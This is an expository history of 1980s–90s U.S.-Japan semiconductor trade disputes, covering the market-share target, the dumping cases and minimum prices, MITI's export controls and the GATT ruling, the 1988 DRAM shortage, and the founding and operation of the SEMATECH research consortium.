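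The new text also contained no penalty. Bartl thought that new sanctions might hurt American electronics firms as much as Japanese ones, and that foreign firms were unlikely to reach 20 percent by December 1992. The SIA was even more pessimistic, and in March 1992 it published a report called "Headed towards Crisis" and demanded immediate action. Foreign firms' share in the last quarter of 1992 was 20.2 percent.

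The SIA had once said that after the share reached 20 percent, it would "float to an appropriate level" without further targets. When a Texas Instruments spokesman said the industry would now be happier with less government involvement, the SIA quickly made clear that it still wanted targets, and some in the industry thought the figure should go up. The share slipped to nearly 18 percent by mid-1993, and Mickey Kantor, President Clinton's trade representative, asked Japan for emergency consultations. He called the agreement a "clear success" but threatened sanctions if the year's average fell short. One MITI official told the Wall Street Journal that such complaints only convinced Japan never to negotiate an arrangement like it again.

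The second agreement expired in the summer of 1996. The accord that replaced it that August had no market-share target and left much of the work to the two countries' industry associations, whose cooperation grew into the World Semiconductor Council.

### Why the share rose

The simplest explanation is that Washington threatened Japan and MITI pressed Japanese companies to buy foreign chips. MITI surveyed companies' purchasing plans, which let it see who was buying too few foreign chips and let the companies know it was watching. Irwin thinks this pressure, together with a bigger American sales effort in Japan, probably accounts for the gradual increase in the foreign share.

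A rival explanation is that Japanese companies would have bought more American chips anyway, because they were building more computers and Intel dominated microprocessors. Irwin rejects this because sales figures by chip type, which Bergsten and Noland published in 1993, show little sign of such a shift in demand. Flamm reached a similar conclusion in a 1996 book. *Stylized Facts of Firm-Level Investment Behavior in the Semiconductor Industry* (Parsons 1999) summarises Flamm's view that most of the foreign gain came from greater market penetration, not from a shift towards American processors. Irwin and Flamm both credit the agreement with raising foreign sales, though they disliked much of it. Parsons considers the question hard to settle because market conditions were changing so fast.

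Irwin also says that a weak Japanese economy helped the share reach its peak. When the total market shrinks and foreign sales hold steady, the foreign share rises. But recession probably explains only part of the jump. Suppose foreign firms sold $2.9 billion of chips in a $20 billion market, or 14.5 percent. For the same sales to make up 20.2 percent, the market would have to shrink to about $14.4 billion, a fall of 28 percent, which is worse than the slump of 1985.

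Japanese participants gave a different account. In 1987 Japanese executives complained that American suppliers were unreliable, having delayed deliveries to Japan during that year's boom and served their American customers first. Two years later the Electronic Industries Association of Japan, the Japanese makers' trade body, argued that American firms were ignoring consumer electronics, which used 41 percent of the chips sold in Japan. It said that unless they entered that business, they would need 40 percent of the computer and equipment market to reach the 20 percent target, and that much of the demand there was for memory chips, which most American firms had stopped making.

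*The Absurd "20% Share Problem"*, a Japanese history of the industry, attributes the meeting of the target "solely" to the "painful procurement efforts of Japanese users". It describes a buyer at a large car maker who said bitterly that he had to buy the chips because the government asked, even if they ended up in the ocean. This is one remembered remark, and the page misdates the Watanabe and Yeutter negotiations to 1991. But it fits the jump in the share just before the deadline and the fall afterwards. Kaufman had the same worry about a late surge in 1993, which he thought would mean that companies were stocking up to meet the target.

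The timing makes it hard to credit the 1987 tariffs directly. They were in force both when the share rose in 1989 and when it stalled in 1990, and the largest jump came after the United States had lifted them. Fear of new tariffs may have done more, along with a public target and a fixed deadline that MITI could cite to every purchasing department in the country. Some buyers also needed less persuading. Sony, which made fewer of its own chips, was already buying more than 20 percent of its chips from American firms before 1986.

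Irwin (1996), in *The U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Trade Conflict*, argues that the American chip industry recovered because it moved out of memory chips, and that the agreement had little to do with the recovery. Irwin accuses people who credit the target of assuming that whatever came first must have been the cause. Kaufman agrees, and adds that the industry seems to have recovered before the foreign share of Japan's market reached 20 percent. Both credit the agreement with bringing American and Japanese companies together in joint ventures.

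### The argument over managed trade

Free-traders objected that a government should negotiate the rules of trade and leave the results to buyers and sellers. The 20 percent figure was hard to defend on economic grounds, and one computer industry association called it "arbitrary at its inception". Meeting the target depended on MITI pressing private buyers, so the United States was strengthening the ministry whose interference it had complained about. Kaufman feared that the companies with the most political influence would gain, whatever the quality of their chips.

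A target can also weaken competition. Parsons cites work by the economist Kala Krishna and colleagues in which a guaranteed share for imports raises prices and profits for both domestic and foreign firms. In a simplified case, if Japanese firms must leave 20 percent of the market to foreigners, they can sell four more chips only when the foreigners sell one more. A Japanese firm therefore has less reason to cut its price to take customers from an American rival, because doing so would lower the foreign share. The American firm knows this and can charge more too.

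Defenders of the target replied that the Japanese market had never been free in the way the objection assumed, given the big companies' buying habits and MITI's influence over them. Asking for "access" had already failed, and a percentage at least let outsiders see whether anything had changed. Laura Tyson, who became President Clinton's chief economic adviser in 1993 and had close contacts in the chip industry, argued that commitments for particular industries were more likely to open Japan than talks about the whole economy. The chip figures give some support to this argument about what works in negotiations, but they do not show that Japanese companies would have chosen the extra American chips in an open market.

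Kaufman accepted that some pressure had been necessary but wanted the United States to use its leverage differently. He proposed that it offer a timetable for ending the targets in exchange for the freedom to buy Japanese companies and for international monitors who would look for hidden MITI barriers. American chip makers had built their position in Europe largely by investing there, and a subsidiary inside Japan could keep selling after Washington lost interest. The plan's weakness, which Kaufman partly conceded, was that most Japanese chip makers were divisions of huge electronics groups, so there was little for an American firm to buy.

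Other exporters noticed that a numerical target had produced results. In 1992 the association of European chip makers, whose members had less than 1 percent of the Japanese market, asked for a target of 5 percent.

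## The 1986 price controls and who paid for them

The other half of the 1986 agreement dealt with prices. Japanese companies promised not to sell certain memory chips in the United States below a minimum price, which the Commerce Department calculated for each company every three months. Japan's government promised to monitor its exporters' prices in the United States and elsewhere. American computer makers bore much of the cost, and foreign chip makers gained more than American ones. The price provisions lasted until 1991, by which time the computer makers had organised well enough to get them removed.

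### Three dumping cases

An American company that suspects foreign rivals of dumping can petition the government. The Commerce Department then calculates the dumping margin, the percentage by which the price it considers fair exceeds the price the exporter charged, and the USITC decides whether the imports injured American producers. If both find against the exporter, importers pay an extra duty equal to the margin.

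The SIA's members could not agree to use this procedure, but any company could use it alone. Micron, a small memory maker in Boise, Idaho, did not then belong to the SIA. On 24 June 1985, ten days after the SIA filed its petition about the Japanese market, Micron accused NEC, Hitachi, Mitsubishi and Oki of dumping 64K DRAMs. In September Intel, AMD and National Semiconductor brought a case over EPROMs (erasable programmable read-only memories), which keep their contents when the power is off. Texas Instruments, the largest American maker of EPROMs, stayed out of that case. It had also declined to co-sponsor Micron's case for fear of damaging its ties in Japan, although it testified in support.

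The government brought the third case itself. Clyde Prestowitz, still at Commerce, thought the talks with Japan needed "shock treatment", and in December 1985 the department opened its own investigation into 256K DRAMs and every later generation, including chips that did not yet exist. Irwin gives the margins that Commerce announced in 1986:

| Chip | Who brought the case | Dumping margins | What happened |
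|---|---|---|---|
| 64K DRAM | Micron | 11.87% to 35.34% (final) | Duties imposed |
| EPROM | Intel, AMD and National Semiconductor | 21.7% to 188% (preliminary) | Suspended |
| 256K DRAM and larger | Commerce Department | 19.8% to 108.72% (preliminary) | Suspended |

Despite these numbers, other parts of the government doubted that there had been an attack on the American industry. The Federal Trade Commission (1986), which enforces competition law, told the USITC that predatory pricing in DRAMs was unlikely. Volokh (1988) explained why in *The Semiconductor Industry and Foreign Competition*, a paper for the free-market Cato Institute. A predator has to raise prices later and keep newcomers out, and the Japanese firms could hardly do that while competing fiercely with one another.

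Commerce did not have to show predation, however. Micron argued that Japanese firms were selling below cost even in Japan, and Commerce looked at 64K sales in the first half of 1985. According to the Federal Trade Commission, Commerce included depreciation and past research in each chip's cost, and where some home prices fell below that cost, it compared the American price with a "constructed value" (roughly the average total cost) instead of the home price. A witness had put the cost of making and marketing a 64K DRAM at $1 to $1.25. By the middle of 1985 the chip sold for $0.75, so a finding of dumping was close to certain.

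It is less certain that the Japanese firms had been losing money. Irwin points out that only one gave Commerce verifiable profit figures for those months, and that this firm had earned more than the 8 percent minimum profit that the law set for constructed values. Commerce then assumed the others should have earned as much, which raised the price it considered fair for them.

The USITC found injury by four votes to two. Anne Brunsdale, who dissented, noted that Japanese DRAMs had fallen from 29.3 percent of American consumption in 1983 to 13.5 percent in 1985. Over the same three years, American and Japanese firms together made a gross profit of $165 million on the 64K chip, despite the crash.

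### From duties to minimum prices

After Commerce published the preliminary margins in March 1986, importers had to post bonds to cover the duties. Early that year, MITI had offered either to set a minimum price on chips exported to the United States or to limit their number. The Americans refused. Either measure would have sent cheap Japanese chips to Europe and Asia, where American chip makers also had customers, and made computer makers in the United States pay more than their foreign rivals, so the SIA wanted higher prices everywhere.

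In the settlement, Commerce suspended the EPROM case and its own DRAM case. The two governments published the terms in GATT's *Arrangement Concerning Trade in Semiconductor Products* (1986) and agreed not to carry out any of them until Commerce had signed suspension agreements with the Japanese companies. *Japan—Trade in Semi-Conductors* (Porges 1989) explains that each company agreed to charge at least the "fair market value" that Commerce calculated for it and to keep reporting its costs and prices. The deadline in the 64K case had already passed, so the duties on those chips stayed. A company that broke its agreement risked duties on its other memory chips as well. Unlike the price controls, the side letter on market share had no formula and no penalty.

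Every quarter, each company reported its American sales and its actual and expected production costs. Commerce used these reports to set the company's minimum price per chip, which covered production costs, a share of plant and research costs, and a profit. The company could not sell in the United States below that price until Commerce issued the next one. Because each company had its own minimum, an efficient producer could still undercut the others.

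Here is an example with invented numbers. A company spends 90 cents on materials and labour for each chip. It also spends $11 million a quarter on its plant, research and overheads, however many chips it makes. Its minimum price, with a profit of 8 percent, depends on its output:

| Invented example | 8 million chips | 10 million chips | 16 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materials and labour | $7.2 million | $9.0 million | $14.4 million |
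| Plant, research and overheads | $11.0 million | $11.0 million | $11.0 million |
| Average cost per chip | $2.28 | $2.00 | $1.59 |
| Minimum price | $2.46 | $2.16 | $1.71 |

Suppose the company makes 10 million chips and American customers will pay only $1.50 each. It would gain 60 cents on every chip it sold at that price, but its minimum price is $2.16, so it loses the orders. If its output then falls to 8 million, its next minimum price rises to $2.46 and it loses more orders. A rival making 16 million chips can charge as little as $1.71. The method therefore favoured large producers and made recovery harder for a company that had cut back.

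The minimum prices had to be based on recent data, because the cost of making a new chip falls quickly as manufacturers gain experience. Commerce based the first ones, issued in August 1986, on old production figures. By late September the American price of a 256K DRAM had almost doubled. This shocked computer makers, who had thought the high dumping margins were a bargaining tool, and they warned that they might have to move production abroad. The SIA tried to calm them by giving Commerce better data, and the next quarter's prices were lower.

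### How MITI raised export prices

The suspension agreements covered only U.S. sales of EPROMs and the larger DRAMs. MITI was to monitor a longer list of products, including microprocessors. For sales to the United States, Japan promised "appropriate actions" to prevent exports below each company's fair value. For other countries, it promised only to "monitor, as appropriate," costs and export prices. American officials took the monitoring pledge as a promise to stop dumping everywhere, but MITI later denied making one.

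MITI had no legal power to set prices, so it adapted its export licensing system. Japanese exporters already needed licences for chips under COCOM, the arrangement by which Western countries kept sensitive technology from the Soviet bloc. From November 1986, MITI officials also examined prices when they processed these licences. GATT's *Japan* (1988), a panel report on a European complaint about the system, describes how it worked. The cost and price form for each product had 35 entries, from production costs and packaging to commissions and rebates. An exporter who failed to report prices, or lied about them, faced up to six months in prison or a fine of 200,000 yen. MITI monitored sales to sixteen countries and territories besides the United States. Together with the United States, they took 97 percent of Japan's chip exports.

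An exporter who truthfully reported a low price faced no formal penalty. MITI told companies when their prices were "extremely below costs" and repeated its request that they stop dumping. It never refused a licence because of price, but issuing one could take from two weeks to several months. Irwin suggests that companies that did not cooperate could face delays.

At first, companies found ways around the controls. Japanese firms raised their American prices and sold less there, which left a surplus in Japan and pushed prices down. Brokers bought chips in Japan and resold them in other countries, mainly in South East Asia, to American buyers avoiding the minimum prices. Stories circulated of traders flying chips to Canada or Mexico and driving them over the border. The boot of a car could hold about 25,000 chips, so a price difference of $2 made one trip worth more than $40,000. Some companies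 used legal routes. Motorola bought unfinished chips from Toshiba, assembled them in Malaysia and shipped them to the United States, where they were exempt from the minimum prices.

Exporters also split large contracts into small ones, because shipments worth less than 1 million yen needed no licence. In January 1987, MITI lowered that limit to 50,000 yen, a few hundred dollars, and the number of licence applications almost doubled. The most direct evidence of cheap sales came in March 1987, when the Central Intelligence Agency lured sales agents for Oki into selling DRAMs in Hong Kong below fair market value. American officials showed the invoices to Japanese negotiators, and the tariffs followed within weeks.

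MITI's other tool was its quarterly forecast of supply and demand. The ministry surveyed chip makers and their large customers, discussed the results with a committee of both, and published an estimate of the production the market needed. Companies were free to ignore it, and they tended to keep producing when demand fell, so MITI had to persuade them to make fewer chips. Japan's government told Washington that it had used administrative guidance in February 1987 to cut production to 23 percent below the previous quarter's level, and that it had then asked for 32 percent below that level in the spring. Irwin gives 10 percent for February, but the government's own account is more direct evidence.

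The SIA accused MITI of creating "artificial shortages". But the SIA had itself demanded higher prices, and customers buy fewer chips when prices rise, so this outcome seems predictable. Prestowitz, who had helped bring about the agreement, called the result a "government-led cartel" and thought MITI had had little choice.

By the middle of 1987 the controls were working. The U.S. International Trade Commission's *International Economic Review* (1988) reported that the grey market dried up quickly and that prices outside the United States rose. It also mentioned accounts of unofficial industry-wide price floors, which may have protected smaller Japanese producers from stronger ones. By November some chips were in short supply. The American government then asked for and received an assurance that Japan was not restricting production.

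### The European complaint

The European Community complained to GATT in October 1986, about a month after the signing. European electronics firms expected to pay more for Japanese chips because of a bargain they had no part in. Governments in Asia and Latin America had the same worry, and several gave the GATT panel figures. Singapore said the price of a DRAM had risen from $1.80 to $2.70 and delivery times had grown from a few weeks to as long as three months. Hong Kong reported that 256K DRAMs cost 20 to 50 percent more in July 1987 than a year earlier, and Brazil reported an increase of 10 to 25 percent. In Europe, the contract price of a 256K DRAM rose from $1.90 in early April 1987 to $2.75 in early October. Demand for computers was recovering in the same months, so MITI cannot have caused all of these increases.

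Article XI of the GATT bars governments from restricting exports except through duties, taxes or other charges. Japan answered that its monitoring was "mere watching". It said companies were avoiding dumping in their own interest, and that Japanese society was not so feudal that firms always did what a ministry asked.

The Japanese government had given Washington a different account in an April 1987 paper, taking credit for the production cuts and for stricter export licensing. The panel quoted that paper in its ruling. Japan had also argued, in an earlier case about farm imports, that administrative guidance counted as a government measure when it was effective.

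The panel decided that a request with no legal force can still break Article XI if companies have good enough reasons to comply and the restriction depends essentially on what the government does. Japanese chip makers had such reasons, because they knew that their government had given its word to Washington and that MITI's data would identify anyone who sold below cost. To judge whether the restriction depended on the government, the panel looked at the months between September 1986 and January 1987, when the controls were still weak. Companies kept producing and selling more than the market needed, and changed course only after MITI tightened its controls. The panel concluded that MITI's requests, monitoring and forecasts together formed a system of export restrictions. Licence delays of up to three months also broke the rules.

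The panel did not condemn the agreement itself or the minimum prices in the United States, which the Europeans had not challenged. It also did not accept the European argument that only an importing country may act against dumping. It found "some evidence" that export prices had risen after MITI acted, but said that too many other things influenced them to give a clear picture. It dismissed the complaint about access to the Japanese market for lack of evidence.

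Each side interpreted the report in its own favor. The Europeans wanted Japan to drop its promise about other countries, while the Americans said Japan still had to keep it and should find a lawful way to do so. The Los Angeles Times article *Japan, U.S. to Discuss GATT Chip Ruling* quotes a MITI official who admitted telling Washington that all the measures had to end and telling the Europeans that only their combination was illegal. The official said, "We try to expand our maneuverability, otherwise we will be squeezed."

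In March 1989 Japan announced a compromise (Raghavan 1989, *Japan Modifies Microchip Export Monitoring*). MITI would collect price information only after the chips had left the country and would abolish the forecast committee. It would still ask companies not to sell below cost, but in general terms and separately from any export control. Other governments said they would judge the new system by its results, since Japanese companies tended to treat official advice as an instruction.

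The European Community had mixed interests in cheap chips because it had chip makers as well as chip users. It opened its own dumping investigations in 1987 and agreed with Japan in 1989 on minimum prices for chips sold in Europe.

### The shortage of 1988

DRAMs normally get cheaper every year they are on the market. The price of a 256K DRAM rose almost 60 percent, from about $2.20 at the end of 1986 to $3.50 at the end of 1988. American buyers also struggled to get enough chips. Long-term contract prices in Japan hardly moved, so Japanese computer makers had an advantage over American ones.

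The main cause of the shortage was another boom in computers. MITI's production cuts made it worse because they had also affected decisions about new factories, which take more than a few months to build. The minimum prices probably had little direct effect by then, because the market price was well above them. EPROM prices support this view, since they did not jump even though Commerce had set minimums for them too. Japanese producers had much less power over EPROM prices because Intel, AMD, Texas Instruments and others had never stopped making EPROMs, while most American firms had left the DRAM business.

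Some economists think the Japanese firms used that power together. Under the controls, each firm had learned to limit its output and had seen the others do the same, and DRAM prices in the United States stayed far above estimates of fair market value even after MITI became less active in 1989. Flamm notes that before 1986 Japanese producers seem to have acted together to restrain themselves only when officials stepped in over trade disputes. Some American buyers suspected the firms of taking revenge for the tariffs. Irwin thinks it more likely that they served their oldest customers first and avoided selling "too much" in the United States.

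The shortage was very profitable for the companies that the Americans had accused of dumping. According to market analysts whom Flamm cites, Japanese producers made $1.2 billion in 1988 on one-megabit DRAMs alone. Higher prices also helped Samsung, Goldstar and Hyundai, the South Korean firms, to enter the market sooner. Gary Hufbauer and Kimberly Ann Elliott, two economists who studied the costs of American trade protection, made a rough estimate of who won and who lost:

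| Group | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| American buyers | −$1.2 billion |
| Foreign producers | +$835 million |
| American producers | +$260 million |
| Jobs in the American chip industry | +2,300 |

On these figures, American buyers lost about $520,000 for each job that the chip industry gained. Arthur Denzau calculated in 1988 that computer manufacturing lost one job for every job saved in DRAMs. Both estimates are rough, but they would have to be far off for the controls to have benefited the United States as a whole.

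### The case for the controls

According to a defence of the agreement published in Tech Monitor during the shortage, Commerce would otherwise have gone ahead with duties of up to 188 percent, which would have raised prices only in the United States and sent computer factories abroad sooner. On this view, the agreement had no effect on prices as long as imports sold for more than they cost to make, as they did in 1988. This is a fair argument for the agreement over duties, but a weaker one for the agreement over doing nothing. The government could have done nothing in the 256K case, since no company had asked it to bring that case.

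A second defence is that the controls may have kept the last two American sellers of DRAMs, Texas Instruments and Micron, in business. According to analysts, DRAMs brought in as much as 60 percent of Texas Instruments' profits by 1988, and Micron's sales grew sixfold between 1986 and 1988. In 1989 Micron earned $106 million on sales of $446 million, a much better margin than IBM's or Intel's. If Micron had failed, American computer makers would have depended almost entirely on Asian suppliers for memory.

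The two defences are hard to reconcile. If the agreement had no effect on prices in 1988, the profits that revived Micron came from the boom in computers. Defenders who credit the agreement with those profits must accept that it helped cause the shortage. The controls had a clearer effect in late 1986 and 1987, when demand was weak and the minimum prices held prices up. That could have mattered a great deal to a small company with almost nothing else to sell. But Micron was also protected by separate duties on 64K DRAMs, which would have existed without the agreement, so it is hard to say how much the minimum prices helped.

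The controls did not bring other American firms back into DRAMs. Several chip and computer companies planned a joint memory factory in 1989, but the plan collapsed within months. Irwin thinks the firms that stayed out made a sensible choice, because microprocessors and similar chips grew faster and earned more.

### The computer makers organise

Computer makers had objected since the first minimum prices were set, but for more than two years they had no effective way to lobby against them. Their main trade association, the American Electronics Association, also included chip makers, and another trade body included Japanese companies. In July 1988 Tandem, a maker of business computers, told the American Electronics Association's board that there was an "urgent need" to change the agreement, but the board essentially ignored the proposal.

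In early 1989 the chief executives of IBM, Tandem and Hewlett-Packard founded the Computer Systems Policy Project (CSPP). They copied the SIA's methods, with a tiny staff and chief executives who did the lobbying themselves. In May they invited other companies to join for $50,000 each, telling them that the chip agreement would be the group's first project. Apple, Compaq and Sun Microsystems were among those that joined. IBM and Hewlett-Packard, which also belonged to the SIA, were now leading the opposition to its main achievement.

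When the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) asked the Bush administration to name Japan a priority target under a new trade law, the Computer Systems Policy Project (CSPP) called the idea "unnecessary and unwise". The trade representative's office had previously taken its position on chips from the SIA, but now it could not negotiate with Japan until the two lobbies settled their differences.

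The computer makers and the SIA could agree on a joint proposal in October 1990 because they cared about different things. The computer makers wanted the minimum prices gone and did not much mind a target for sales in Japan, as long as any sanctions fell on someone else. Most SIA members wanted the sales target and no longer made DRAMs. Under the proposal, Commerce would stop collecting cost and price data and issuing minimum prices. The two groups declared the price provisions a "success" to spare the SIA embarrassment, and asked for a fast procedure in case dumping returned. The two governments followed the proposal closely in their agreement of June 1991, and a senior American negotiator said that the differences were mostly technical.

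Companies could still bring ordinary dumping cases. In April 1992 Micron accused South Korean firms of dumping DRAMs of one megabit and larger. Relying on information from Micron, Commerce gave Samsung a preliminary margin of 87.40 percent. The Koreans offered a deal like Japan's, with price monitoring and a promise of measurable growth in purchases of American chips. Micron opposed it, and Commerce did not pursue the offer. The Korean firms then supplied data on their own production costs, and Commerce cut Samsung's margin to 0.74 percent.

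## SEMATECH: rivals and the Pentagon share a research centre

In August 1987 fourteen American companies that made or used chips, many of them direct competitors, founded a research centre called SEMATECH, short for "semiconductor manufacturing technology". The Defense Department agreed to pay about half its costs, and the government had put in about $850 million by the time federal funding ended in 1996. The companies first planned to develop better ways of making chips in a shared factory. Within two years they had turned much of their attention to the firms that sold them machinery, partly because rivals could work together more easily on other companies' products than on their own.

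### Earlier attempts at joint research

SEMATECH's founders had in mind Japan's VLSI project, MITI's joint research programme of 1976 to 1979. Japanese chip makers worked together in it on very large-scale integration, meaning chips with a great many components. People in the industry generally thought the project had helped bring Japanese factories up to the best standard in the world. At a symposium recorded in the National Research Council's *The U.S. Experience* (2003), Kenneth Flamm noted the irony that Japan largely dropped such projects in the 1980s and took them up again in the 1990s, after SEMATECH.

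Japanese chip factories were more productive than American ones. Chip makers work on wafers, discs of silicon that each hold many copies of a chip. Gordon Moore, a founder of Intel, told the symposium that American plants got 80 to 90 percent of their wafers to the end of the production line, while Japanese plants got 98 percent. Japanese plants also turned out two to three times as many wafers in the same time with the same machines. American firms had thought their quality was acceptable because no customer had asked for better. Moore suspected that customers didn't know better chips existed until Japanese firms sold them some.

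Antitrust law was an obstacle to a joint response. In 1982 fourteen computer and chip companies met to discuss a Japanese government plan for a new kind of computer. *Assessing the Success of Dual Use Programs* (Benzmiller, 2011) reports that they worried the Justice Department might treat even the meeting as collusion. The SIA lobbied for a change, and in 1984 Congress passed the National Cooperative Research Act, which required courts to weigh the benefits of a joint research venture against any harm to competition. Companies that registered their venture with the government would owe only actual damages if they lost a lawsuit, not the usual triple damages. The act covered "precompetitive" work, such as basic research and standards, that comes before anyone has a product to sell.

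Nine of SEMATECH's fourteen founders had already tried joint research in one or both of two earlier programmes. The Pentagon's Very High Speed Integrated Circuit programme began in 1980 and was supposed to bring commercial chip makers back to military work. Motorola, Texas Instruments and National Semiconductor had high hopes for it, but the armed services wanted chips they could soon put into weapons, and export rules threatened to stop companies from selling the results abroad. The commercial firms lost interest, and the experience made them determined to keep the military from directing SEMATECH.

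The other programme, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, grew out of the 1982 meeting and took no such direction from the Pentagon. Its members could choose which research projects to pay for. This attracted 34 companies by 1984, but the budget was only about $40 million and the membership fell to 28 by 1987. Successive chief executives changed the research to please the members, and projects planned for five to ten years were replaced by ones that took less than three.

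### The Defense Science Board's warning

In 1986 Charles Sporck of National Semiconductor, one of the executives who had lobbied Washington in 1981, urged the industry to act together on manufacturing. The SIA polled its members and set up a task force. One early plan was a factory to make and sell DRAMs. According to Reason's *DRAM Scam*, the companies still making DRAMs did not want a new competitor, and IBM feared it would have to buy the chips if nobody else did. The planners settled for research, and SEMATECH's charter barred it from making chips for sale.

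Meanwhile the Pentagon had asked the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts, how the decline of American chip makers affected its weapons. The board's task force compared Japan and the United States on 25 chip products and processes. Japan led in 12, the United States led in 5, and they were about level in 8. The task force concluded that this threatened weapons that relied on superior electronics. Its report leaked in December 1986 and came out officially in February 1987. It recommended that the Pentagon spend $200 million a year for five years on a manufacturing institute.

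The Reason article was by Brink Lindsey, a lawyer for foreign clients in trade cases, and appeared while SEMATECH was seeking more federal money. Lindsey noted that the board's panel included people from companies that later joined SEMATECH. He also argued that the military did not depend much on Japanese memory, because its weapons relied mostly on specialised chips, in which American firms still led, and it could buy memory from Texas Instruments, Micron, IBM or AT&T. The board's count of 25 technologies may still have been right, but a count of who leads in manufacturing does not show that the Pentagon was about to run short of chips.

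Officials told the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, that the government could justify paying for a private research consortium only on grounds of national security, and that no agency other than the Defense Department had enough money. GAO's *Federal Research* (1989) also records the Congressional Budget Office's broader argument for a subsidy, which was that each company tends to do too little chip research because the results can benefit companies that did not pay for it.

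Congress authorised the funding in December 1987. It expected to give $100 million a year for five years, half of what the board had recommended, with the companies matching it. Clark McFadden, a lawyer who chaired the symposium's session on SEMATECH, thought the companies would probably not have formed the consortium without the government. Federal involvement gave them a sense of urgency and made most of them feel they could not risk being left out.

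### What each side promised

The fourteen members included the merchant firms Intel, AMD, Motorola, National Semiconductor, Texas Instruments and Micron, along with IBM, AT&T, Hewlett-Packard and Digital Equipment. Together they accounted for about 80 percent of American chip sales. Each paid dues of 1 percent of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million a year, according to Whetsell, Leiblein and Wagner (2019), in *Between Promise and Performance*. A company that mainly built electronic equipment could pay on the chips it bought instead. The minimum and maximum made membership expensive for small companies and cheap for very large ones:

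| Yearly chip sales | Dues | Dues as a share of sales |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $1 million | 5% |
| $100 million | $1 million | 1% |
| $500 million | $5 million | 1% |
| $1.5 billion | $15 million | 1% |
| $3 billion | $15 million | 0.5% |

Members promised full support for four years and had to give two years' notice before leaving. They also lent SEMATECH their own engineers, usually for two years. In September 1989 it had 181 of them, between 3 and 27 from each company. Members that paid higher dues could send more engineers, who would bring back what they learned. SEMATECH promised not to hire any of them permanently unless their employer agreed.

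Federal, state and local governments together could pay no more than half of the research costs. Several states competed to host the centre, and Texas won by providing a site in Austin, an office building and a partly converted warehouse. The members also agreed to match the value of Texas's contribution.

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, oversaw the work. It approved SEMATECH's yearly plans and sent a non-voting member to the board, but Congress limited the Pentagon's power to change the research. CSIS's *Implementing the CHIPS Act* recommends SEMATECH as a model for the National Semiconductor Technology Center, which Congress authorised in 2022. It stresses that the money came as grants rather than through a procurement contract, which would have fixed the work and milestones in advance.

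DARPA had some leverage before it paid. In the spring of 1988 it wanted clearer goals and at least 20 percent of the budget spent outside SEMATECH, and the consortium agreed. DARPA also told the board to appoint a chief executive or lose the funding, according to Benzmiller. The board soon chose Robert Noyce of Intel.

### Rivals in one building

William Spencer, who succeeded Noyce in 1990, remembered an engineer whose company had told her to "listen, don't talk, and lock your file cabinet" (National Academies, *A Lesson About Precompetitive Collaboration*). Her employer had good reason to be cautious. A chip maker can patent a design, but much of a factory's productivity comes from many small settings and habits that a competitor could copy after a conversation.

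The members also disagreed about what they were paying for, with some expecting SEMATECH to hand them the next generation of manufacturing technology and others expecting joint research on how to run a factory. The first plan had two production lines. IBM contributed the design and process for a four-megabit DRAM, and AT&T contributed those for another kind of memory chip. According to Moore, this produced little progress despite heavy spending. The centre could not learn much about manufacturing without running a factory at full volume, and it could not sell what such a factory would make. T.J. Rodgers, the president of Cypress Semiconductor and SEMATECH's most vocal critic, had said from the start that learning without manufacturing was a "preposterous charter".

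In 1989 an internal study found that SEMATECH's members planned to buy less than 40 percent of the equipment for their advanced factories from American suppliers. The American equipment industry's share of the world market fell from 69 percent in 1983 to 45 percent in 1990. Many suppliers were small companies with a single product, and they often failed when it became obsolete. SEMATECH cut its own process research, dropped work on testing and packaging chips, and gave contracts to equipment makers. The founders had planned to spend more than 80 percent of the budget in-house, but by 1991 about 48 percent went to outside research, and the Austin factory was running at about 60 percent of capacity.

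The stated reason for this change, and probably the main one, was the condition of the suppliers. But the new work also suited companies that kept secrets from one another. A more reliable machine for etching wafers helped every member, and none had to disclose its own methods. SEMATECH could set performance targets that all the members wanted, pay a supplier to meet them, and test the result once on behalf of all fourteen members. It also persuaded members to tell suppliers more about how the suppliers' machines performed in the factory. GAO's *Federal Research* (1992) reports that executives at 23 of 26 suppliers thought relations with the members had improved since the members adopted guidelines for sharing this information in 1990.

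Subsidies did not always save a supplier. SEMATECH put $75 million into GCA, an American maker of steppers, the machines that project circuit patterns onto wafers. It installed fourteen GCA steppers, worth about $2 million each, at four members' factories, but GCA still closed.

### Sharing without giving much away

SEMATECH's members could compare their performance anonymously through "blind benchmarking". Each company submitted about 50 measures, and everyone received the results without names, so a company could recognise only its own figures. One member discovered that it paid more for electricity than any of the others and used the data to negotiate a lower rate.

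Moore said that once members began talking, they found they had been guarding similar trade secrets and working on the same problems. By the early 1990s SEMATECH was holding more than 200 meetings a year on chip manufacturing. Engineers on loan to SEMATECH promoted their employers' pet projects, so it had to set up an investment council to decide which contracts to fund.

The members also helped draw up roadmaps, which were timetables for the technical advances that the whole industry would need. The SIA led much of this work, and the practice was older than SEMATECH, but SEMATECH's workshops advanced it. Equipment makers could learn from a roadmap what their customers would want several years ahead, and chip makers could learn when the machines would be ready. Companies had to agree on dates and specifications, but they did not have to disclose how they would meet them.

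The chip makers had to agree to move together from wafers 200 millimetres across to 300-millimetre ones, because equipment makers could not afford to develop new generations of machines for both sizes. Some suppliers later complained that SEMATECH had encouraged them to invest before the chip makers were willing to buy.

### Dues, milestones and audits

The members' obligation to contribute money was the easiest to check. Before the government paid an instalment, SEMATECH's accountant had to certify how much the members had contributed. By 24 July 1989, members had paid about $143 million and DARPA about $142 million.

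The accountant, Price Waterhouse, also audited SEMATECH every year, and GAO reviewed the audits. The findings mostly concerned bookkeeping. GAO's *Federal Research* (1990) found that the accounts for 1988 were fair overall but did not disclose interest that SEMATECH owed the Treasury. It also found that SEMATECH had accounted improperly for contributions from members and the state. The accounts for 1990 left out payments to a former chief operating officer, which GAO had asked SEMATECH to disclose.

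Another problem was that some members were federal contractors and could include their SEMATECH dues in the overhead they charged to the government. Taxpayers would then have paid part of the members' half as well as the government's. At least two companies did this, and GAO suggested that Congress take it into account when setting SEMATECH's funding. A later survey of all fourteen members found that the practice was not a major problem.

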